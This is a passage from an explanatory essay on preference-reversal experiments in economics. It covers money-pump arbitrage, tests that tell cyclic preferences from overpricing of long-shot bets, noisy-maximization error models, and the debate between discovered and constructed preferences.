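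Changing the form of the answer can reduce reversals even when subjects gain no experience. In *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, Collins and James (2015) found fewer reversals when subjects valued bets in probabilities instead of money. In their data, people who made more errors within a task could show fewer reversals between tasks. Collins and James conclude that reducing reversals requires only a better match with people's choices, "not necessarily rational behavior at any deeper level."

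### Used cars and delayed payments

Auctions for roulette bets are still unlike most buying and selling. Braga reviews two 1994 studies in which the economist Peter Bohm had subjects make more ordinary decisions, without arbitrage or repeated rounds.

In one experiment, 26 students who wanted to buy a used car chose between an old Volvo and an old Opel and bid for both. Bohm treated the dull but reliable Volvo as a kind of P-bet and the Opel, which was more fun but more likely to break down, as a kind of $-bet. No one reversed. Twenty-two students bid more for the car they had chosen, and the other four bid the same for both. Braga doubts that the cars resembled the two bets closely enough to expect reversals. The students also had five days to think about a single pair, which made it easy to keep their answers consistent.

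Bohm's other study is more informative because the same decision did produce reversals when the payments were hypothetical. Finance students and bank employees chose between 1,000 Swedish kronor payable in three months and 1,200 payable in fifteen, and put a value on each. Depending on the group, between 62% and 81% of those who chose the earlier payment valued the later one more highly. Fewer than 15% of those who chose the later payment made the opposite reversal. When another 32 students bid in an auction for real payments, the rates were 15% among those who chose the earlier payment and 18% among those who chose the later one.

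Financial training alone did not reduce reversals, since trained people answering hypothetical questions reversed as often as anyone. Real payments seem to have reduced them, though they had not done so for Grether and Plott's subjects. Braga suggests that both may be needed, but Bohm did not test real payments on people without financial training, and the group with real payments was small.

These results do not show that people in ordinary markets need a money pump to become consistent, or that markets always make them consistent. Braga notes that people get plenty of practice at buying coffee or newspapers but very little at buying houses or choosing jobs. But they can spend weeks thinking about a house, while subjects in experiments often have less than an hour for a dozen decisions.

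### What arbitrage has in common with experience

Arbitrage and experience without arbitrage can both narrow the gaps between people's prices and lower what they ask for $-bets. Lower $-bet prices are particularly weak evidence that people learned anything from their arbitrage losses, because shaping and bad luck on the bets can also lower these prices.

Low market prices and losses on the $-bet can push down its price whichever bet a person prefers. Someone who chooses the $-bet and at first prices it higher may end up pricing it below the P-bet, which is a non-standard reversal. In an arbitrage experiment, that reversal would cost her money, just as a standard one would. She therefore has no reason to keep lowering her price once it agrees with her choice, and good reason to raise it again if she goes too far. Arbitrage should reduce both standard and non-standard reversals, while experience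 may only replace one kind with the other.

The total reversal rates are consistent with this, though they come from experiments with different bets and procedures. Chu and Chu's subjects reversed on 35% of first pairs and 8% of third pairs. With selling prices, Loomes and colleagues' students reversed in 34% of cases in the first round and 35% in the sixth. In Cox and Grether's paid second-price auction, the rate fell from 48% to 30%. But Berg and colleagues' subjects, who went through one delayed arbitrage round per reversal, later reversed on 27% of pairs, compared with 28% for those who had only repeated the tasks. Arbitrage may therefore have a clear advantage only when the losses come straight after the conflicting answers and continue until the answers agree.

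Markets can also correct a mistake that arbitrage does not. The subject who escapes the money pump by pricing both bets at $9 would miss every reasonable offer in an auction, so she would have a reason to lower both prices.

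## Finding out what the trades exploited: cycles, overpricing or error

If a subject chooses the P-bet over the $-bet but prices the P-bet at $3 and the $-bet at $5, a trader can take $2 from her. The trade uses only her choice and her two prices, so it earns $2 whatever the reason for her answers and doesn't reveal that reason. She may have cyclic preferences, preferring the P-bet to the $-bet, the $-bet to $4 in cash, and $4 in cash to the P-bet. In that case both her prices are accurate. She may instead price gambles by a different rule from the one she uses for choosing, and would take $4 over the $-bet if offered both. Or she may have one stable ranking and have made a slip that she would probably not repeat.

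A person with cyclic preferences could lose money without naming a price. If she owned the P-bet, she would pay a cent to swap it for $4, another cent to swap the $4 for the $-bet, and a third to get the P-bet back. Someone who had only overpriced the $-bet would refuse the second swap, because she would rather keep the $4. Experimenters can distinguish cyclic preferences from overpricing by asking people to choose between each bet and cash.

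### Adding a sure sum

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, had subjects price both bets in a pair, choose between them, and also choose between each bet and a sure sum, X. The extra choices can help explain a standard reversal when X lies between the two prices, as $4 does in the example. A subject who prices the $-bet at $5 and the P-bet at $3 should choose the $-bet over $4, and $4 over the P-bet. If she does both, her prices agree with her choices between bets and cash, and her three choices form a cycle. Any other answer means that she overpriced the $-bet, underpriced the P-bet, or both.

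| $-bet or X? | P-bet or X? | Diagnosis | Share of diagnosable reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-bet | X | Cyclic preferences | 10.0% |
| X | X | $-bet overpriced | 65.5% |
| $-bet | P-bet | P-bet underpriced | 6.1% |
| X | P-bet | Both prices wrong | 18.4% |

Overpricing of the $-bet thus played a part in 84% of these reversals. Tversky and his co-authors attributed the overpricing to scale compatibility, the idea that people give extra weight to features of an option that are in the same units as their answer. Prices are in dollars, so a $16 prize influences a price more than a choice. The P-bet's $4 prize leaves much less room for overpricing. Lichtenstein's student had priced the $-bet this way, starting from its prize.

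The payment method in this study ruled out the BDM procedure as the cause of the reversals. Subjects who could win money had an even chance of playing the bet they had chosen or the bet they had priced higher, so they never sold anything. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) object in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* that only the order of the prices mattered under this method. A subject could double both prices without losing anything, so it is unsafe to conclude that a price was too high.

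They also point out that a fixed X can miss a cycle. Suppose a subject would take the $-bet over any sum below $4.20 and the P-bet over any sum below $3.80, yet chooses the P-bet over the $-bet. Her preferences are cyclic, but only an X between $3.80 and $4.20 will reveal it. If she also overprices the $-bet at $6 and X is $5, she prefers the cash to either bet, and her reversal counts only as overpricing. The 10% share may therefore be too low.

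### Cycles without any prices

A more direct way to look for cycles is to leave prices out altogether. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991), in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, gave 200 people nothing but choices. In one set of three options, a numbered ticket decided what each option paid:

| | Tickets 1–30 | Tickets 31–60 | Tickets 61–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-bet | £18 | £0 | £0 |
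| P-bet | £8 | £8 | £0 |
| Sure sum | £4 | £4 | £4 |

Loomes and Sugden had earlier proposed regret theory, which predicts cycles in one direction. According to the theory, people compare what two options would pay on the same ticket, and a large difference counts for more than the smaller differences that add up to it. If Ψ(*x*, *y*) is the pull of getting *x* where the other option pays *y*, then for *x* > *y* > *z*,

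Ψ(*x*, *z*) > Ψ(*x*, *y*) + Ψ(*y*, *z*).

Squaring the difference in value has this property. Suppose £4, £8 and £18 are worth 3, 5.2 and 10 units to someone, and £0 is worth nothing. Multiplying each squared difference by its probability gives the following comparisons:

- P-bet against $-bet: 0.3 × 5.2² = 8.1 for the P-bet and 0.3 × 4.8² = 6.9 for the $-bet, so she chooses the P-bet.
- Sure £4 against P-bet: 0.4 × 3² = 3.6 for the cash and 0.6 × 2.2² = 2.9 for the P-bet, so she chooses the cash.
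- $-bet against sure £4: 0.3 × 7² = 14.7 for the $-bet and 0.7 × 3² = 6.3 for the cash, so she chooses the $-bet.

If this person also stated accurate prices, she would price the $-bet above £4 and the P-bet below £4, and so make a standard reversal. Regret theory does not allow the opposite cycle for options laid out like these.

The experimenters usually printed all three choices from a set on the same sheet, and they let people change their answers before handing them in, which made it easy to be consistent. Even so, 169 of the 1,000 responses to the ten sets were cycles in the predicted direction, and 35 were cycles in the other. Among the people, 98 cycled only in the predicted direction and 19 only in the other. Scale compatibility between prizes and prices cannot explain this, since nobody stated a price.

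The 17% rate of cycling here is also higher than the sure-sum test would suggest. Standard reversals made up 26% of responses in Grether and Plott's paid group. If a tenth of those were cycles, as the sure-sum test suggests, cycles would make up under 3% of responses. The bets were different, but a gap that large needs some explanation.

Sopher and Gigliotti argued in 1993 that random error alone might have produced the lopsided cycles, and Loomes and Pogrebna give an example of how it could. In it, 100 people with no underlying cyclic preferences each value the two bets equally on average but are much less sure about the $-bet. When the experimenter offers a sum somewhat above that common value, they still choose the $-bet over the cash 27% of the time, but the P-bet over the cash only 7% of the time. They choose between the two bets at random. The chance of a cycle in the predicted direction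 is then 0.5 × 0.27 × 0.93, or about 13%, and the chance of the opposite cycle is 0.5 × 0.07 × 0.73, or under 3%.

To reduce the effect of noise, Loomes and Pogrebna asked the same questions repeatedly. In their second experiment, 184 people chose eight times between a 25% chance of £50 and an 80% chance of £12. They also chose four times between each bet and each whole-pound sum from £4 to £11. How often a person chose a bet over cash gives an estimate of the sum at which they were equally likely to choose either. Only 13 people usually chose one bet while their cash choices put a higher value on the other. Twelve of them showed the standard reversal, so a few people may well have cyclic preferences, but 7% of the sample is far too few to account for the usual rate of reversals.

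The same people also priced each bet four times by moving a slider under the BDM rules. Loomes and Pogrebna avoided any mention of buying or selling.

| | $-bet | P-bet |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | £12.50 | £9.60 |
| Average value inferred from cash choices | £6.55 | £8.18 |
| Average stated price | £18.32 | £8.87 |

When stated prices replaced the values inferred from choices, reversals rose from 13 to 118, and all but one were standard. A trader who sold the $-bet and bought back the P-bet would make £9.45 at the average stated prices but lose £1.63 at the inferred values. Almost half the sample (85 people) priced the $-bet above £12 yet chose the P-bet all eight times, although the P-bet could not pay more than £12.

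This is good evidence for overpricing, and it comes from a method that rewarded accurate prices. It differs from the 1990 diagnosis in that people slightly overpriced the P-bet too. Loomes and Pogrebna do not treat choices as the true preferences, so "overpriced" here means only that the price was higher than the same person's choices implied.

### Stable preferences with two error rates

Lichtenstein and Slovic's test for carelessness has since become the standard way of asking whether error alone could explain a set of answers. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz call the underlying hypothesis noisy maximization, and in *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals* they write the model with three unknowns:

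- *q* is the share of people who truly prefer the P-bet.
- *r* is the chance of choosing the bet one likes less.
- *s* is the chance of pricing the bet one likes less above the other.

A standard reversal can then come about in two ways. Someone who prefers the P-bet may choose correctly and get the prices the wrong way round, or someone who prefers the $-bet may slip in choosing and price correctly. Assuming that the two errors are independent, the expected shares are:

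| | P-bet priced higher | $-bet priced higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the P-bet | *a* = *q*(1 − *r*)(1 − *s*) + (1 − *q*)*rs* | *b* = *q*(1 − *r*)*s* + (1 − *q*)*r*(1 − *s*) |
| Chose the $-bet | *c* = *qr*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*)*s* | *d* = *qrs* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*)(1 − *s*) |

Adding the top row gives *a* + *b* = *q* + *r*(1 − 2*q*), and adding the left column gives *a* + *c* = *q* + *s*(1 − 2*q*). The formula for *q* is the one Lichtenstein and Slovic used, and once *q* is known, both error rates follow:

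*q*(1 − *q*) = (*ad* − *bc*) / [(*a* + *d*) − (*b* + *c*)]

*r* = (*a* + *b* − *q*) / (1 − 2*q*)

*s* = (*a* + *c* − *q*) / (1 − 2*q*)

In Grether and Plott's paid group, the four shares were 9.9%, 26.4%, 8.4% and 55.3%. The first equation becomes

*q*(1 − *q*) = (0.0547 − 0.0222) / (0.652 − 0.348) = 0.107,

which gives *q* = 0.12. (The other root, 0.88, would require people to be wrong more often than right.) The error rates are then *r* = (0.363 − 0.122)/0.756 = 0.32 and *s* = (0.183 − 0.122)/0.756 = 0.08. Putting these three numbers back into the table reproduces the data.

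Under the error model fitted to Grether and Plott's data, only about one person in eight really preferred the P-bet, and nearly all the standard reversals came from people who preferred the $-bet but chose the P-bet by mistake. Tversky and his co-authors instead attributed reversals to how people priced the bets.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment has no such solution, because *q*(1 − *q*) would have to be 0.29, above its maximum of 0.25. The model's closest fit has *q* = 0.12, no pricing errors and 46% of choices wrong, which is close to choosing by coin toss. This fit predicts about 55 non-standard reversals, but there were 32.

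### Does payment turn reversals into noise?

Lichtenstein and Slovic's men gambled with imaginary stakes, while Grether and Plott's paid group played for real money. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz wondered whether this difference explained why the model failed for one group and worked for the other. In *Preference reversals* (2010), a reanalysis of earlier experiments, they concluded that when the payment method rewarded honest answers, the model fitted "as well as any model possibly could."

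Experimenters have to play a gamble to pay people for its outcome, so the earlier experiments could not separate the effect of payment from the effect of play. For their 2013 paper on the play-out effect, the three researchers ran new sessions in which everyone received a flat $20. Some subjects only answered questions about the gambles. Others also saw the experimenter draw numbered balls after each decision and collected points that had no monetary value.

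| | Responses | Chose the P-bet | Priced the P-bet higher | Reversals | Error model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier experiments, unpaid and not played | 4,644 | 52% | 32% | 41% | Rejected |
| New sessions, not played | 134 | 67% | 40% | 41% | Rejected |
| New sessions, played but unpaid | 141 | 60% | 50% | 39% | Not rejected |
| Earlier experiments, played and paid | 3,185 | 41% | 28% | 36% | Exact fit |

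Playing and paying hardly changed how often people reversed, but they narrowed the gap between the share who chose the P-bet and the share who priced it higher. That gap equals the surplus of standard over non-standard reversals. A trader would have found about as many reversals to exploit in each group, but a larger share of them would have been non-standard in the groups that played.

The evidence for an effect of play-out itself is modest. The surplus was 28% of responses in the new sessions without play and 11% with it. That difference would be a little over two standard errors if the responses were independent, but they were not, because each subject responded to several pairs.

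*The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals* also reports sessions in which the experimenters gave people a strong reason to prefer one bet. Points from the gambles set the size of the winning area on a prize wheel, and for some subjects the experimenters converted the points in a way that penalized risk. Among those who faced this penalty and could win money, reversals fell to 16%, and the model's estimate of *q* rose to 0.99. People evidently make fewer mistakes when they have a clear preference, and the usual pairs, with nearly equal expected values, may give them little reason to prefer either bet.

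### Reasons to doubt the error model

An exact fit is weak evidence for the model. The four shares must add up to 100%, so the data contain only three independent numbers, and the model has three unknowns. Braga, in *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*, notes that this makes an ordinary test of fit impossible. One can reject the model only when the equations have no sensible solution, as happened with Lichtenstein and Slovic's data. The main source of error also differs between the solutions. For Grether and Plott's paid group, the estimated error rate is four times as high for choices as for prices. For the new group that played without pay, it is zero for choices and 39% for prices.

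Braga also objects to the assumption of a single pricing error rate. Suppose a careless subject prices a 97% chance of £8 (the P-bet) and a 31% chance of £32 (the $-bet), and for each bet is equally likely to name any price between zero and the prize. Three times in four, her price for the $-bet exceeds £8 and is therefore higher than her price for the P-bet. Otherwise both prices fall between zero and £8, and either is equally likely to be higher. She therefore prices the $-bet higher 0.75 + 0.125 = 87.5% of the time. That is her error rate if she prefers the P-bet, but if she prefers the $-bet, her error rate is 12.5%. Careless pricing can therefore produce more standard reversals than nonstandard ones without scale compatibility. The two-error-rate model's failure to fit Lichtenstein and Slovic's data does not rule out pricing errors whose rate depends on which bet the subject prefers.

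Repeated answers are a better test, because random errors should change from one occasion to the next. In Loomes and Pogrebna's second experiment, 127 of the 184 people chose the P-bet all eight times. With an error rate of 32%, someone who preferred the $-bet would do that about once in 10,000 attempts, so nearly all of these people must have preferred the P-bet. Yet after pricing each bet four times, 102 of them, or four in five, gave the $-bet the higher median price, which is too many to attribute to random error.

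The two-error-rate equations confirm this. When each person is classified by their usual choice and median prices, with ties left out, the four cells contain 24, 117, 1 and 34 people. The formula then gives *q*(1 − *q*) = −0.07, which is impossible. These people had real payments at stake, so incentives do not always make answers consistent with noisy maximization.

Their prices were not careless in Braga's sense either. People who put a high price on one $-bet also tended to put a high price on another, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But the correlation between a person's price for the $-bet and the value inferred from their cash choices was only 0.17. Loomes and Pogrebna conclude that people price bets by a fairly regular process that is quite different from the one they use to choose.

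### Changing the scale and timing the choices

If prices go wrong because they are in dollars, another scale should produce fewer reversals. Collins and James tested this with 60 subjects, one of whose 90 decisions counted for money. In the new task, a subject owned some cash and named the lowest chance of winning a fixed prize for which she would give it up. For instance, she might say that she would trade $9 for a 40% chance of $40, and $8 for an 80% chance of $12. If she then chose the chance of $12 over the chance of $40, she reversed. (Before offering the choice, the experimenters shifted her stated chances by a percentage point or two, so that she was not indifferent.)

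Subjects reversed in 48% of cases with money prices and 27% with probabilities. Collins and James also fitted a model of random choice to each person's answers. Unlike the two-error-rate model, it lets the chance of a mistake depend on the prizes and probabilities.

| | Standard, observed | Standard, predicted | Non-standard, observed | Non-standard, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money prices | 45% | 21% | 3% | 20% |
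| Probabilities | 17% | 23% | 10% | 10% |

The model's predictions are close for probabilities but far off for money, where it predicts equal numbers of the two kinds of reversal. Comparing the kinds across the two tasks is risky, because each probability pair was built to allow only one kind. But the model's failure with money prices doesn't depend on that comparison. Collins and James conclude that noise explains the reversals that remain after changing the scale, and that the money scale causes the rest.

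Another result from the same data casts doubt on the idea that people have stable preferences. A person's estimated taste for risk in one task did not predict her taste for risk in another, although her tendency to answer erratically did carry over between tasks.

Carlos Alós-Ferrer and three other economists timed people's choices and also concluded that reversals have a mixture of causes. In *Preference reversals* (2016), they assume that people choose according to their true preferences but price with random error, and that they overprice $-bets on average. People take longer to choose between two bets they like almost equally, and a small pricing error is enough to reverse the order of such bets. Choices should therefore be slower when they are part of a reversal.

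In an experiment with 141 students, participants took significantly longer to choose the P-bet when they priced the $-bet higher (a standard reversal) than when their prices agreed with the choice. The evidence on non-standard reversals was weaker, with a clear difference in response times under one payment method and none under the BDM procedure. The students also priced every lottery both before and after choosing. Under the BDM procedure, non-standard reversals were rarer with the later prices, while standard reversals were about as common. This would be expected if making choices reduces some of the noise but not the overpricing.

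In a second experiment, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues had subjects rank the bets instead of pricing them, so subjects did not give answers in dollars. Standard reversals became rare, and choices in the remaining reversals were still slow. The result supports scale compatibility and suggests that noise causes some reversals even without overpricing.

The timing evidence does not mean that people who reverse are nearly indifferent. Lichtenstein and Slovic's male subjects rated their preference for the P-bet just as strong when they reversed as when they did not, and most of those who reversed in Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment chose the P-bet every time. A person who overprices the $-bet by £12 will reverse even if she strongly prefers the P-bet. Near-indifference matters more when the overpricing is small.

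### What repeated losses should do in each case

The causes lead to different predictions about how people respond to arbitrage, and experimenters have tested some of them.

| Cause | Expected response to losses | Evidence from arbitrage |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic preferences | Answers may change to stop the losses, but choices between bets and cash still form a cycle | Not tested |
| Overpriced $-bets | $-bet prices fall and choices stay the same | Found in several experiments |
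| Errors mainly in choosing | Choices change and prices stay the same | Contradicted |
| Errors mainly in pricing | Prices move in whichever direction corrects the slip, and both kinds of reversal become rarer | Partly tested |

Overpricing predicts the lower $-bet prices that Cherry and his colleagues saw after arbitrage. These prices also count against the error model as fitted to Grether and Plott's data. If people had preferred the $-bet all along and chosen the P-bet by mistake, most of them should have switched to the $-bet after a loss, but most kept choosing the P-bet.

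The drop in $-bet prices is weaker evidence against cyclic preferences. When trades are binding, a person whose preferences really are cyclic has to misreport something to stop losing money, and the price of the $-bet is the easiest answer to change. She might lower her stated price from $5 to $2.90 and still choose the $-bet over $4 in cash. The arbitrage experiments recorded only prices and choices between bets, so their data could not distinguish her from someone who had corrected an exaggerated price.

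If reversals were pure error, and everyone erred at the same rate and learned nothing from losses, a person who had just reversed would be no more likely than anyone else to reverse when she saw the pair again. In Chu and Chu's experiment, subjects who had just reversed did so again about 40% of the time, close to the 35% for the whole group on its first attempt. But only 8% reversed on the third pair, so any error rate must have fallen. Without separate counts of standard and non-standard reversals, it is unclear whether subjects became more careful in general or set lower prices for long shots.

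Experimenters could learn much more by classifying subjects before running the arbitrage rounds. Each subject would first choose several times between each bet and a range of sure sums, as in Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment. Subjects whose cash choices contradict their price for the $-bet already have a consistent ranking, and should need only a round or two to start following it. Subjects whose choices form a stable cycle have no such ranking. If they also stopped losing money, repeating the cash choices would show whether the cycle had gone.

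## Judging whether exploitation changed preferences or only answers

A subject can stop losing money without working out what she wants. Suppose she chose the P-bet but priced it at $3 and the $-bet at $3.80, so each arbitrage round costs her 80 cents. Any one of the following changes will protect her. The last two columns show what she would take if her new answers were accurate.

| Change | Bet she ranks higher | P-bet or $3.20 in cash? | $-bet or $3.20 in cash? |
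|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers the $-bet's price to $2.90 | P-bet | Cash | Cash |
| Raises the P-bet's price to $3.90 | P-bet | P-bet | $-bet |
| Prices both bets at $3.40 | P-bet by choice, neither by price | P-bet | $-bet |
| Chooses the $-bet instead | $-bet | Cash | $-bet |

Each row describes a person with different preferences. Someone who lowered the $-bet's price would sell either bet for $3.20, whereas someone who raised the P-bet's price would keep both. An experimenter who knows only that the losses stopped cannot tell which row describes the subject.

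The new answers may not reveal much either, because many different answers would protect a subject from the trades. If she keeps choosing the P-bet and states prices in whole cents up to $4, 80,601 pairs of prices will protect her. She may have picked hers because it matched what the bets were worth to her, or because it was the first safe pair she thought of.

Equal prices are especially hard to interpret. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* describes an earlier experiment in which people adjusted pairs of options, such as two baseball players with different batting averages and home-run totals, until they found them equally good. When they later chose between the matched options, they tended to take the one that was better on the more important attribute rather than choosing at random. Similarly, a subject who prices both bets at $3.40 may still prefer the P-bet, so a trader could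 profit by charging her a cent to swap the other bet for it.

In the arbitrage experiments, most people kept their choices and lowered their prices for the $-bet. The lower price could be a better estimate of what the bet was worth to them, or just a number that protected them from losing money. Chu and Chu's subjects never played the bets, so they had no financial reason to prefer an accurate price to a safe one.

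### The case for discovered preferences

Charles Plott, whose experiments with Grether had failed to eliminate preference reversals, later argued in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996) that people have stable preferences but need practice to discover them. According to Sugden's summary of this discovered preference hypothesis in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (2024), biases can influence people who face an unfamiliar task, but with enough incentive and experience they arrive at "considered choices" that reflect what they wanted all along.

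On this account, a subject who prices the $-bet at $5 is making a beginner's mistake. Few people have ever priced a roulette bet, and a bad price costs them little under the BDM procedure. An arbitrage round shows her that something is wrong and gives her a reason to reconsider. Braga and Starmer (2005), in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis*, explain that standard theory would then survive, because the anomalies would be errors in how people report their preferences, not faults in the preferences themselves.

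The best evidence for Plott's view is that people who had learned about the money pump also lowered their prices for long shots outside the reversal task, where they had nothing to gain. The fall in prices also fits his view. In Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment, which involved no arbitrage, people's average price for the $-bet was almost three times the value their choices implied, so a lower price would usually have been closer to that value.

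Trading without arbitrage provides a harder test. In the repeated auctions that Loomes and colleagues ran, students' selling prices for the $-bet exceeded their buying prices by an average of £1.46 in the first round and £0.53 in the sixth. If the students had been discovering what the bet was worth to them, each student's two prices should have converged, but only 20 of the 175 students gave the same value as buyer and seller in the first round, and only 20 did so in the sixth. The average gap shrank partly because the number who made the opposite mistake, valuing the bet more highly as buyers than as sellers, rose from 34 to 66. The P-bet results fit Plott's view better, since the number of matching values rose from 34 to 51. But the spread of the differences hardly changed for either bet, and Loomes and colleagues conclude that trading brought the range of selling prices into line with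 the range of buying prices without making anyone's values more precise.

They also cite an experiment by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in which subjects named the payment they would accept to listen to an annoying sound. In each market, the people who asked for the least received the market price and heard the sound. Although these people had heard the sound they were pricing, arbitrary numbers that the experimenters had introduced kept influencing prices as the market was repeated. If the subjects were discovering a stable dislike of the sound, that influence should have faded.

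A defender of Plott can always reply that people needed more practice. Sugden quotes a published comment on Plott's paper in which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman objected to this kind of reasoning. Kahneman thought that Plott treated rational behaviour as needing no explanation and used psychology only to explain errors. He compared this with studying eyesight by explaining only illusions. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a cue to distance, and the same cue helps them judge distances accurately in clear air. Similarly, a good theory of pricing should explain both the $5 price before arbitrage and the lower price after it.

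Plott gives a more pragmatic reason for keeping the standard theory in *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets*. He accepts that direct tests can reject it but argues that no alternative accomplishes as much. That is a good reason for an economist to use the theory to predict how a market will behave, but it isn't evidence that a particular subject had a stable value for the $-bet before being asked.

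### The case for constructed preferences

Slovic and Lichtenstein think that a subject often has no fixed value for a bet before she is asked. Slovic argues that when a decision is important, complex or unfamiliar, people work out a preference on the spot, using a method that depends on the question. He quotes Tversky and Thaler's story about three baseball umpires. The first says he calls pitches as he sees them, the second says he calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Tversky and Thaler thought the research on reversals fitted the third umpire best.

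This view has the advantage of having predicted the reversals. If they occur because prizes and prices are both in dollars, replacing the cash prizes should also make them less common. When Slovic, Griffin and Tversky used prizes such as a dinner for two or a week's free cinema, reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

Similar conflicts appear in choices that don't involve gambles. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic described two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but cost more per life saved. When people chose between them, 67% picked the one that saved more lives. Other people saw the same problem with one number missing and filled it in to make the programmes equally attractive. When the missing number was the cost of the more expensive programme, $55 million in the original problem, a lower answer implied that $55 million was too much. Only 4% of the answers implied a preference for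 the programme that most people had chosen. A gap that large is hard to dismiss as a few beginners' mistakes, though the comparison is between different groups of people.

The lasting effect of arbitrage is harder to explain if people construct their preferences as they decide. Simon and colleagues (2008) concluded from research on other decisions that people construct preferences for the decision at hand, and that these preferences don't constrain later decisions. If the same were true here, a subject who had lowered one price to escape the trades should have gone back to overpricing the next long shot. Cherry and Shogren's subjects did not, at least within the same session.

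Slovic could answer that those subjects had learned a new way to construct a price, perhaps by starting from a lower number. He accepts that penalties can make people consistent, and writes, with some exaggeration, that Chu and Chu and later Cox and Grether "eradicated" reversals. But if constructed preferences can either persist or vanish after the decision, the idea of construction doesn't predict how arbitrage will affect them. The idea is testable only when someone specifies how people construct their preferences, as Lichtenstein and Slovic did when they predicted that people would start from the prize.

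An experimenter could test the two views by giving people different arbitrary starting points before the arbitrage. She might ask half her subjects whether they would sell the $-bet for $2 and the other half whether they would sell it for $9, then trade with everyone until each person's answers were consistent. If people were discovering an existing value, the two groups should end up with similar prices. If they were constructing one, the $9 group should still name higher prices, even though both groups had become equally consistent.

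The two views also lead to different advice for dealing with an inconsistent person. Plott's view suggests giving her practice and time. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic wanted the designers of environmental surveys to work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects", helping people build a value they can defend. Arbitrage does not provide that help. Lichtenstein's student understood that his answers conflicted but still could not decide how to change them.

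### Do people correct inconsistencies once they notice them?

Kahneman had once taken a position close to Plott's. In their 1979 paper on prospect theory, he and Tversky presented extensive evidence that people violate expected utility theory, then remarked that people normally correct such anomalies when they realize their preferences are inconsistent. Sugden points out that Kahneman and Tversky were making two factual claims: that people want to obey the rules of rational choice, and that they change their preferences when they discover a violation. They gave no evidence for either in the paper. Sugden suspects the remark was a tactical concession to economists.

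The experiments on reversals give the remark some support. Nine of the eleven men whom Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed eventually changed an answer, though the interviewer was pressing them to. The economist Colin Camerer reports that many well-informed subjects who violate expected utility theory refuse to change their preferences and instead reject the theory's axioms. Rejecting an axiom is easier to defend than ranking the same two bets in opposite ways, so his observation is stronger evidence against the remark in general than against the remark as applied to reversals.

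Kahneman's view had become more complicated by 2015, when he and Sugden discussed it by email. He described an informal test that asked people whether they would replace a lost theatre ticket, and whether they would still buy a ticket if they had lost the same amount of cash instead. People asked about the lost ticket first often switched from not buying to buying when asked about the lost cash. Those asked about the cash first said they would buy in both cases. Kahneman inferred that people regarded the lost-cash answer as closer to what they really wanted. With other problems, including one that describes the same outcomes as lives saved or lives lost, he found that people who saw their two answers conflict were "dumbfounded" and could not say which was right.

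Subjects who reverse their preferences may have given a mistaken answer, or they may have no settled preference between the bets. To find out which, an experimenter could show subjects their conflicting answers without trading, ask which one they stood by, and vary whether they chose or priced first. If most stood by their choice in both orders, the lower $-bet prices after arbitrage would look like corrections. If they stood by whichever answer they gave last, or could not decide, the losses would have forced them to settle a question on which they had no view.

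### Did the subjects act as money pumps?

Experimenters took real money from people by trading on their inconsistent answers, but none of the main tests showed that people keep agreeing to trades that make them poorer. People in online forums sometimes claim that experimenters have tested the money pump and that participants did act as money pumps. Slovic similarly writes that Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien's procedure turned inconsistent participants into "money pumps". These descriptions are accurate if they mean only that experimenters took the money, but they also suggest that participants kept agreeing to losing trades.

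| | Real money lost | Free to refuse | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lichtenstein's interview with the student | No | Yes | One |
| Lichtenstein and Slovic's other interviews | No trades | Does not apply | None |
| Berg and colleagues | Yes | No | One per reversal |
| Chu and Chu | Yes | No | Repeated until answers agreed |

Chu and Chu came closest to supporting the stronger version of the claim, since some of their subjects lost money on a pair of bets, saw the pair again and gave answers that lost them more. But those subjects could not refuse the trades, and Lichtenstein's student, who could have refused, had only imaginary points to lose. To support the stronger version, experimenters would have to offer repeated, voluntary trades for real money.

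### Exploitation outside the laboratory

As Loomes and colleagues argue, people seldom meet an open money pump outside confidence tricks, and simple rules such as ignoring unsolicited offers probably protect them better than consistent preferences do. These rules work whatever a person's preferences are, so the fact that ordinary people do not go bankrupt through circular trades is not evidence that their preferences are coherent.

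Competition also protects people. Loomes and colleagues note that a trader can pump an individual only if he has monopoly access to her, as the experimenters did. Suppose both bets sell for $3.85 elsewhere, and a lone trader charges our subject $5 for the $-bet and pays her $3 for the P-bet. A rival could win her business by charging $4.50 and paying $3.50, which would cut her loss from $2 to $1. Further competition would push both prices towards $3.85 and her loss towards zero. She would still be willing to pay $5 for the $-bet, but nobody could charge her that much.

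Arbitrage is common in real markets, where professionals make a living from it. If a bet sells for $5 in one place and $3.85 in another, they buy it at the lower price and sell it at the higher one until the prices meet. Loomes and colleagues accept that professional arbitrage does much to determine market prices, but say that it affects ordinary consumers only indirectly.

The example shows how professional arbitrage can make market prices consistent without making the subject's preferences coherent. With both bets at $3.85, she buys the $-bet because she values it at $5. She then swaps it for the P-bet, which she would rather play, and sells that for $3.85 because she values it at only $3. She has completed the whole cycle and lost nothing except any fees. Because the market's prices are consistent, she avoids the loss that might have led her to reconsider.

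Market prices can therefore be orderly even if many traders are not coherent. This weakens the argument that people must be coherent because incoherent people lose money in markets. But the subject's answers still conflict, and a trader who was her only trading partner could still exploit them.

### Consistency in the laboratory and the supermarket

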